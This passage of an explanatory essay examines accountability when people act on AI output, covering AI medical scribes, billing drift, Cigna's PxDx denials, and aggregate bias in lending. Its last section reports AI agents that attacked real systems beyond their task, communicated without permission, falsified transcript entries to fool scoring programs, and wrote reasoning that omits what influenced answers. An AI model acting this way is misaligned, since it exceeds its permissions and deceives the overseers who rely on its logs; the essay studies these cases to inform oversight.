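Typing takes effort, so doctors usually type only what they think matters. If Dr. Cole had typed "no chest pain on stairs" herself, another doctor could reasonably infer that she had considered whether Paul had a heart problem. But an AI scribe may include the same words just because somebody said them.

Suppose Paul also mentioned losing some weight, but Dr. Cole was looking for his X-ray and didn't take it in. If she had typed the note herself, she would have left it out. The scribe includes it, and she signs after a quick look. The next doctor gets a useful fact, but may also assume that Dr. Cole knew about the weight loss and wasn't worried by it. An investigator looking into a late cancer diagnosis would probably assume the same.

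The note then records the conversation better but captures less of what Dr. Cole knew. It also omits what she thought but never said, such as the possibility of gout. A psychiatry clinician told Guo and colleagues that the drafts of assessments and plans were "severely lacking", because the work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say.

Doctors' own words don't always show exactly what they think either. One specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case it turns out to be lupus. Others add detail so that insurers will pay for the visit. These habits predate scribes, but they mean that an edit in the doctor's own words can reflect what the doctor wants on file as well as what they believe.

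A signed note usually doesn't show which sentences came from the software, and extra length makes that harder to work out. Among frequent users in the Hawaii pilot, notes grew by 7 percent, from 5,741 to 6,121 characters. A longer note may also support a higher bill.

### What is left when someone disputes the note?

Hospitals keep signed notes for years, but the recording often lasts only a few weeks. In the Hawaii pilot, the scribe company deleted audio and transcripts after 30 days, and Meijer and de Jong's hospital in Amsterdam deletes the audio after one week.

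There are good privacy reasons for this. A recording contains everything people said, including remarks about relatives who never agreed to a recording. If hackers stole a clinic's recordings, they would have its patients' voices as well as their diagnoses. Patients may also worry that the company will use the recordings to train its models, which it can't do with recordings that it has deleted. Hospitals have a less noble reason too, because lawyers can demand any recording that still exists, and it may show that a doctor ignored a complaint. (US courts expect organizations to stop deleting relevant material once they can see a lawsuit coming, but that is usually long after 30 days.)

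Deletion can also hurt the doctor. Suppose Paul has a heart attack eight months later, and his family asks why Dr. Cole ordered no heart tests for a man who had reported chest pain when climbing stairs.

| What survives | What it shows about the chest pain |
|---|---|
| Audio | Dr. Cole asked about it, and Paul said no |
| Transcript | The question appears under Paul's name, with no answer |
| First draft | The software wrote the sentence |
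| Signed note | Dr. Cole approved the sentence |

If only the signed note survives, Dr. Cole has to persuade a court that her own record is wrong. The transcript might help her a little, because the words look like a question, but it could also seem to confirm the note. The first draft would prove that she hadn't typed the sentence herself, but it wouldn't show whether the sentence was true. It would also raise the question of why she had left it in.

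Even patients who find a mistake early may not get it corrected. In the United States they can ask for a correction, but the clinic can refuse if it considers the note accurate. Once the audio is gone, the clinic has to choose between the patient's memory and a note its clinician signed.

Keeping the first draft would intrude on privacy much less than keeping the audio, since most of the draft ends up in the signed note. It is also practical, as the team at Irvine could compare drafts with final versions from a period of more than ten months because the hospital still had both. Kuhn warns that drafts, transcripts and other leftovers may become evidence in court. That gives lawyers a reason to recommend deleting them, even though investigators would want them kept.

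### The patient who read about his own consent

In July 2025 a patient visited a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, where Lichtenstein works. The patient later learned from his notes that the clinic had recorded the appointment with Abridge's scribe, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He filed a proposed class action in late November. The complaint alleges that Sharp recorded patients secretly and that their notes falsely documented their consent (KPBS, 2025).

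These are allegations, and the case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered it in spring 2026. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that on 8 April 2026 patients filed a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian organizations that use Abridge.

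California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a sentence about consent in the note is the clinic's evidence that it acted lawfully. If the sentence is standard text that appears whether or not the doctor asked, it can't show that any patient agreed, even those who did. The patient at Sharp could challenge it only because he read his notes and remembered the visit.

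A recording wouldn't necessarily settle a dispute over whether the doctor asked permission to use the AI scribe. A careful doctor asks before switching it on, so the audio may begin after the patient has agreed and sound much the same as if the doctor had never asked.

The entry "Patient consented to recording" can be accurate without showing what the patient understood. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which 81.6 percent of patients agreed to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3 percent agreed after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. The entry would be accurate after either explanation. At Kaiser Permanente, mental health clinicians have to get consent before using the scribe, but several told reporters that the process doesn't include an explanation of how the information is handled, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might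 be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

### Ontario's audit

A clinic might hope that someone competent has checked an AI scribe before a doctor uses it. Supply Ontario, a government agency, approved 20 scribes that health care providers could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose them.

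Supply Ontario sent every company the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made at least one kind of serious mistake.

- Nine invented information, including a statement that the doctor had found no masses and referrals that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
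- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

The accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of the 530 available points, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points overall but no minimum for accuracy, so a company could have been approved with an accuracy score of zero.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not in real appointments, as Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports. That is true, and two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. But these were the products that passed. The companies had also produced their notes offline, where they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. (They had to declare that the notes were unedited.)

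A group of doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario's reliance on what companies reported about their own products was more concerning than the hallucinations. Eleven of the 20 companies had supplied no outside security audit or certification.

The auditor general also found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note. She recommended requiring confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether that was feasible. But a doctor could confirm a review that never took place, as with the drug factory manager's "approval".

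### Can a full clinic check every line?

The official advice is to read the draft and correct it. OntarioMD, which helps Ontario's doctors use digital tools, has issued guidelines on reviewing notes manually. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, holds them responsible for checking the accuracy of records an AI scribe creates. Kuhn notes that US clinicians also remain responsible for whatever they sign.

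NHS England also set a requirement for the product itself in April 2025, when it told health organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the UK regulator. But Class I is the lowest risk category, and manufacturers largely assess these devices themselves. Topaz and colleagues write that most scribes in the United States count as administrative tools and face no specific oversight from the FDA.

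Meijer and de Jong now recommend reading every line of an AI draft before signing it. This is stricter than most guidance, and they admit it lengthens the time between patients. As specialists, they were used to glancing at a junior doctor's note before signing it, but they found this unsafe with AI drafts. A junior doctor's mistakes are fairly predictable, but an AI scribe once put advice to continue chemotherapy in a cardiology note because the patient had described their cancer treatment.

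Clinicians who read each note in full have little time to spare. The average note by frequent users in Hawaii was 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words. Reading it at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes a little over four minutes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed a similar time, 4.5 minutes on average, to edit each draft, which comes to an hour and a half a day for twenty patients. The frequent users in Hawaii spent an average of 5.6 minutes on each appointment's notes, enough to read everything once and have about a minute and a half left for corrections. Doctors can safely skim some of the text, such as imported test results, but they have to stop and think about the rest.

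Checking properly therefore takes up much of the time the scribe was supposed to save. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians in simulated visits spent 36.3 percent of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one, but the visits weren't significantly shorter once the researchers counted time for reviewing and editing. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study, which compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. According to Kuhn, users saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled visits and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. If managers fill the saved minutes with more appointments, clinicians will have less time to check.

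The timing of the review may matter as much as its length. A doctor who signs all the day's notes at six o'clock has to remember what each of twenty patients said, including brief answers like "uh-uh". Reading each draft between appointments is more reliable, but it keeps the next patient waiting.

Guo and colleagues suggest concentrating on the details that could do the most harm, such as drug names, doses, tests and how certain a diagnosis is. That is realistic, but it might not have caught the sentence about Paul's chest pain. Some of the clinicians they interviewed also summarize the visit aloud before it ends. Dr. Cole could have said, "So, a sore left knee, probably arthritis, and no chest pain." The scribe would have had a clear statement to work from, and Paul could have corrected her if she got anything wrong.

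## Can many understandable actions add up to something nobody understands?

Suppose every doctor at Dr. Cole's clinic reads each draft in full and signs only what they agree with. At the end of the year, the insurer may still find that the clinic's visits cost more on average than they used to, and nobody will be able to tell why from any one note. An average cost describes the whole set of visits, just as an approval rate describes a whole set of loan files. An auditor who inspects each record separately can therefore find nothing wrong and miss a problem that exists only in the records as a whole.

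This is aggregate illegibility, and it can arise in at least three ways.

The simplest way this can happen is through a small bias that repeats. Suppose an AI tool slightly favors one kind of applicant, and loan officers tend to follow it in close cases. A reasonable officer could have made any one of the resulting decisions, so the bias becomes visible only when somebody counts them.

Changes can also interact. Suppose one engineer makes a payment program resend a payment if the bank hasn't answered within 30 seconds. Another, working on a different part of the program, lets slow banks take up to 60 seconds to answer. Both changes are sensible and pass review, but some customers of slow banks now pay twice. Checking for this means looking at changes together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GitHub's 128 pull requests, for example, contain 8,128 possible pairs. The changes in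 most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer who sees one change at a time can't tell which pairs interact.

The third way is drift, where people judge each step against the previous one and never against the start. Suppose an AI tool drafts a new lending guideline every quarter, and a manager compares it with the old one. Each draft raises the limit on debt payments by one percentage point and includes a decent reason. After three years the limit has gone from 45 to 57 percent of income. The manager would probably have refused that increase if anyone had proposed it all at once.

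### How many files would an auditor need?

Suppose a bank approves half of its city loan applicants and half of its rural ones. It then adopts an AI tool whose advice raises the approval rate for city applicants to 52 percent. Among 9,800 city applicants, that adds 196 approvals for a total of 5,096, so about one approval in 26 is extra. Those 196 files look like the others because they are borderline cases that an officer could defend approving.

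An auditor could compare the two groups' approval rates instead. The usual standard is a 5 percent significance level, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

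Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Substituting the bank's figures gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

| Approval rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 and 60 percent | About 385 |
| 50 and 55 percent | About 1,560 |
| 50 and 52 percent | About 9,800 |
| 50 and 51 percent | About 39,200 |

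An officer who decides 1,000 applications a year, half from each group, would need almost twenty years to produce enough cases to detect the bias. A bank with fifty such officers would have them in under five months. So the officers can't detect the bias from their own work, however careful they are, but the bank can.

Finding a difference doesn't show that the tool caused it, since city applicants may have started earning more that year. An auditor who compares twenty pairs of groups should also expect about one false alarm.

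### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

For more than a decade, the US health insurer Cigna has used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checks claims against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each test or treatment. If a claim doesn't match the list, one of Cigna's doctors signs a denial. ProPublica, which reviewed internal records with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that pace.

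Each patient could still get a letter with a doctor's name and a reason. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got one denying payment for a $350 blood test. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually decided that the test was justified. He couldn't learn from the letter that the doctor who signed it had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

He also couldn't see the most important decision, which was to put a test on the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without looking at the patient's file. According to an internal presentation, adding it would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. Few people fight over sums like that, and in another document the company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A mistake in the list could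 therefore affect thousands of people before anyone looked at more than a few of their files.

Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides of a lawsuit signed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that PxDx was designed to speed up payment of valid claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though PxDx is certainly much simpler than a language model.

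No court had ruled on whether PxDx was lawful when the parties last reported on the case, in August 2026. In the main decision so far, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California took the patients' allegations as true to decide whether their case could go ahead. The patients alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors had made the decisions, since they had signed them. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

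The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't pointed to specific plan terms that entitled them to the money. Claims about the review process survived for some of them. But three of the six patients couldn't sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for them. The patients argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, and most such evidence would be in Cigna's own files.

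By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the case. Under the schedule the two sides proposed, they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the patients can sue as a class. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Do AI scribes raise the bill?

US doctors bill an office visit at a level based on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. A fuller note can support a higher level, so AI scribes could raise bills across a whole health system even if doctors can defend each note.

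The most careful study is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), from the University of California, San Francisco. Using data from 1.2 million visits, Holmgren, Fenton and others tracked physicians before and after they got a scribe and compared them with colleagues who didn't have one. Physicians with scribes billed 0.04 more relative value units per visit, the measure Medicare and many insurers use to set fees. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Altogether they billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers denied their claims no more often than before.

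At those rates, 0.04 units comes to about $1.30. Nobody could tell from a single note whether it had cost $1.30 too much. Holmgren and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the increase came from more care, more accurate billing or overbilling. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe.

Other reported effects are larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a Texas cancer practice where doctors documented 4.1 diagnoses per visit with scribes, up from 3.0. It also cites an 11 percent rise in physicians' work units at Riverside Health in Virginia, although that figure comes from the company that sells the scribe.

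In *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, the health data company Trilliant Health tracked six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. This is weak evidence about the scribes' effect, because the study had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and adoption grew quickly only near the end of the period. But it does illustrate drift. At one system, the share for established patients rose from 40.9 to 52.7 percent, an average of less than two points a year.

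### Overbilling or fuller recording?

Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. A scribe that captures these details will raise bills that used to be too low. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from the main US hospital association, offers a different explanation, which is that hospitals are treating sicker patients because the population is ageing and simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics.

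Insurers are more suspicious. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They looked at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the payment for a delivery. In the hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 percent of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3 percent in early 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

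Some of that growth may have been overdue. These hospitals started well below the others, where the figure stayed at about 8 percent, so roughly half of the increase only brought them level. Patients with mild anaemia also don't need a transfusion. But one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of admissions, and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for it. Fuller recording doesn't explain that. (The auditor was an insurer with an interest in the answer, and it had picked one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.)

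Whether AI caused the increase is much less certain. Wennberg and colleagues infer a causal link from timing, because hospitals were adopting scribes and AI coding tools in the same years. They didn't compare hospitals that used these tools with hospitals that didn't.

The insurers' estimates of the total cost also vary. HFMA (2026), an association for health care finance staff, reports an estimate of $2.3 billion over three years. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later estimate of $942 million through 2025. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system, not AI. Insurers and providers in the Peterson institute's working group did agree that billing levels had risen, especially in 2025, but Axios reports that good data for that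 year don't exist yet.

Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely, because it would require a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That is a fair argument against deliberate fraud, but it doesn't rule out overbilling, because doctors who use the same software can all shift in the same direction without agreeing to or even noticing it.

Trilliant Health also says that the evidence needed to audit these bills exists, since scribes create a digital record of every visit. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed notes. But many organizations will have deleted the audio before an insurer asks for it.

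Insurers are responding with their own automation. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Each side has an understandable reason, but the combination could hurt a small clinic that never bought a scribe. Its notes are shorter, so insurers may cut its claims more often. It may also get lower rates if insurers reduce everyone's fees to offset the higher billing elsewhere.

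### Software in which every change passed review

Code reviewers approve changes to a program, but usually nobody has the job of approving the program as a whole. The computer scientist Peter Naur described the danger in his 1985 paper *Programming as Theory Building*. The team that wrote a compiler gave another team the code, full documentation and advice. The new team's additions worked, but they ignored what the original design could already do. About ten years later, Naur wrote, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. He concluded that the real knowledge of a program is in its programmers' heads and that documents can't fully replace it.

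AI could make this happen faster. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software development at the University of Victoria, wrote in February 2026 about a student team that got stuck seven or eight weeks into a project, when even simple changes broke something unexpected. The students first blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this cognitive debt. This example involves only one student team, and beginners got into similar trouble before AI.

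Duplication is easier to measure. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, examined 211 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2024. Copied lines rose from 8.3 percent of changes in 2021 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganizing old code to reuse it, fell from about 25 percent to under 10 percent. A reviewer who sees a new function for checking email addresses can confirm that it works. But a reviewer who doesn't know the rest of the program won't notice that it already has three such functions, and a programmer who later fixes a fault in one of the four may leave it in the others.

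Some evidence also links AI use to less stable software. Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software professionals every year, estimated in 2024 that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2 percent drop in the stability of software releases. In 2025 it found that teams using more AI released software faster, but still less reliably. These are correlations from surveys, and they mostly predate the agents that now write whole programs.

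The practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed in 2026 are at very different stages of adopting AI. A development lead at an aviation software company said that AI generates 22 percent of its production code. A manager in a government ministry said that 94 percent of staff use generative AI every day while colleagues are still writing the rules for it. From the interviews, Bosch and colleagues derived eight things an organization needs to get right, including whether people can trace and understand what the system does. Another is how much authority the organization gives AI. They propose that trouble starts when that authority exceeds what the other seven can support, but they haven't tested this.

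So the evidence that teams understand whole programs less well than they used to is suggestive at best. A direct test would be to ask several members of a team to predict how a change in one part of a program will affect another, and to repeat this every six months. The test would have to allow for the fact that a team can manage without any one person understanding the whole program. The Linux kernel's developers manage this way because somebody understands each part and they know whom to ask about the connections.

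### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The railway was the only reliable way in or out of town in bad weather, but on most days people preferred to drive or fly. Together, their choices left the railway with too few passengers to survive, although they might have paid to keep it if anyone had asked. An investigator could have interviewed every traveller and got an honest, sensible reason for each trip, but no traveller would have mentioned closing the railway.

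Haldane found a similar pattern in banking. In the years before 2008, each bank tried to reduce its risk by expanding into new kinds of business, but most chose the same ones and ended up with similar assets and ways of managing risk. A supervisor who examined one bank would have seen sensible diversification, even though the system as a whole had become less diverse and the same shock could hit nearly every bank. Haldane also warns that a long calm period is weak evidence of safety, because such a system can absorb many small shocks and then fail when one hits a large, well-connected bank.

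Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over those roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement can look reasonable to whoever makes it, because the AI is cheaper or better. The changes also reinforce each other, since a company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI. They think people could permanently lose most of their influence this way, even if no AI system seizes power.

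Nearly all of this is argument, and nobody has observed a society losing control of its institutions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with historical comparisons, such as governments that can ignore their citizens because they live off oil revenue, but political scientists disagree about how strong that effect is. People could also use AI to follow what their governments are doing, or vote for limits once the trend becomes obvious. The most convincing part of the argument is that the trend might not become obvious, because no single step would look like a decision to give up control.

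It is also relevant when people carry out AI-advised decisions. A society that required a person to sign every decision would still appear on paper to be run by people. If most signers followed the advice they were given, as Jill did, the signatures would make the loss of influence harder to see.

### Weren't totals always hard to read?

Even without AI, people can evidently produce totals that none of their records explain. Kahn was writing about cars and trains, and hospitals were billing for sicker patients long before AI scribes. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study of the years 2012 to 2016 in which hospital payments rose with the recorded severity of cases, although patients' illnesses hadn't become correspondingly worse. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that overbilling of this kind earned hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019.

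AI does change how much work is involved and how similar it is. Suppose 100 loan officers each lean by two percentage points, at random, towards either city or rural applicants. Their biases mostly cancel out, leaving a typical lean of about 0.2 points across the bank (2 divided by the square root of 100). If all 100 follow the same tool, and it leans two points towards city applicants, the whole bank does too. If ten other banks buy the tool, they will lean the same way, and rural applicants won't be able to avoid the bias by switching between them. But the supplier could correct all of them with one update, which is much easier than retraining a thousand officers.

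Good individual records also make the statistics possible. Holmgren and colleagues could estimate an effect of $1.30 a visit because the hospital's records showed which physicians had a scribe and when they got it. Wennberg and colleagues had to rely on timing because a claim doesn't show whether AI drafted the note or suggested the diagnosis.

Missing labels make detection much harder. Suppose AI advice raises approvals from 50 to 52 percent, but the bank fails to label so many advised cases that half of the files marked "no AI" involved it. Those files will have an approval rate of 51 percent. The measured gap shrinks to one point, and an auditor needs about 39,200 cases in each group to detect it, instead of 9,800.

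### Who can see the pooled records, and who has to look?

The people who hold the combined records usually collected them for some other purpose.

| Pooled records | Who holds them | What the holder mainly wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx denials per doctor | Cigna | How quickly doctors clear cases |
| Claims from many hospitals | Insurers | Whether hospitals overbill |
| AI drafts and signed notes | Hospitals and scribe companies | How much time and money scribes bring in |
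| The history of a program's code | The company, or everyone if it is open source | Who changed what |

Cigna's monthly scorecards showed the number of denials for each doctor, which is exactly what a regulator would have wanted to see, but Cigna used them to track its doctors' workload. Patients had only their own letters, and the public found out because somebody showed the scorecards to reporters. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers pooled claims from plans with about 62 million members to study hospitals, but they have little reason to publish an equally thorough study of their own denials. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, points out that employers, patients and taxpayers may bear part of any extra cost from AI scribes, yet patients, at least, can't see anyone's claims except their own.

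Having the data also doesn't oblige anyone to analyse them. A bank's lending department may assume the tool's supplier checks for bias, while the supplier assumes the bank does, since only the bank has the applicants' files. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how their products perform in use, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later.

US mortgage lending comes closest to solving this. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most large lenders have to report every application. Each report includes the applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the application. Anyone can download the data and compare approval rates across a city, and journalists and researchers regularly do. Since 2018 lenders have also had to report which automated system assessed the application and what it recommended. The public version leaves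 out the recommendation, so only regulators can check how often lenders followed it.

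## Would an AI agent acting alone leave a clearer record?

US mortgage regulators can see what the software recommended, but they usually have no record of what the loan officer thought of it. Software can log every input, command and intermediate step, while a person leaves only a signature and their own memory of the decision. Anyone who cares about records could reasonably conclude that lenders should let the software decide alone.

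Suppose the AI agent that repaired the sales report had kept a full log. The auditor could read the error message it started from, the repairs that failed, the text in which the model chose the schema-wide command, and the result of each step. The engineer who ran the same command by hand could give the auditor only the command and what they remembered four months later.

| | Person who acts on AI advice | AI agent acting alone |
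|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A named person, if nobody else uses the account | A model and a login, but no person who chose the step |
| What happened | The final command | Every command and its result |
| Why | A short stated reason, or a memory | Reasoning written before each step, which may omit what mattered |
| Completeness | Often lacks the advice | Can be nearly complete |
| Resistance to alteration | Good if the person can't edit the log | Good if the agent can't edit the log |
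| Questions later | The person can answer, under oath if necessary | Copies of the model can answer, if the company still runs it |

Two investigations in 2026 tested how much an outsider can learn from agents' logs.

### What the transcripts showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two of them from an organization that independently evaluates AI systems, six days on its premises to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

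From these, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace many instructions from the agent that issued them to the agent that carried them out. An AI analysis of the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had shown interest in the program that scored their tests, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it."

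Few investigations of 700 people would produce as much evidence. Employees don't write down a reason before each step, and those who knew they were breaking the rules would probably avoid putting it in writing.

But the record had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sequence. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity. After looking for the actions that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages, the researchers estimated that they had slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' main message board. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July. They interviewed nine researchers but couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

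About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests that seemed aimed at fooling the scoring program, not people. METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification. An engineer with administrator access to a database can also tamper with its log. Keeping the log where the agent or engineer can't reach it protects against tampering in both cases.

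Outsiders also needed OpenAI's cooperation to see any of this. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although the researchers said the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### A stated reason that Anthropic stopped believing

In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, a belief it had regularly stated in its reasoning.

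In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had said. By then its researchers had rerun the same model from saved points in the transcripts, which they couldn't have done with a human suspect.

The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence, but something about the context changed how it interpreted it.

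The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems were real. It now wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, much as it had without the new evidence. Casting doubt on Mythos 5's stated reason made little difference to what it did, whereas Ruth and Omar would have approved the loan once somebody corrected the debt figure. The reason still had some influence. When the researchers added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

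Rerunning a model can also show that good behaviour was partly luck. In another incident, a model recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. Someone who read only the original log would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

These experiments are limited because an edited transcript may not reproduce the original situation and the model starts partway through a course of action. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. A transcript also doesn't show where a motive came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask how such motives arise from training and deployment. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased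 reasoning and found no single cause.

### Does the written reasoning match what produced the answer?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. In the usual test, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

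Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time, but both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method mattered more than model size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) or invited them to agree with the user (53.9 percent).

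These percentages depend on how the answers are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the difference between 25 percent and 89.9 percent should not be read as a measured improvement. Neither study covers the most capable commercial models of late 2026. Disclosure may also be selective. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 94.6 percent for harmful hints but less than 2 percent for helpful ones.

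An auditor would learn much less from the final answer alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the answers with the reasoning behind them in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model.

| Where the model referred to the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4 percent |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 percent |
| Final answer only | 0.5 percent |
| Neither | 11.8 percent |

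Someone who saw only the answers would find the hint in about a third of cases, and someone who also saw the reasoning would find it in 88 percent. The study searched the reasoning for keywords, so it may have counted cases where the model mentioned the hint without admitting that it had followed it. An engineer who pastes only a chatbot's answer into a work ticket therefore saves the part more likely to leave out what influenced it.

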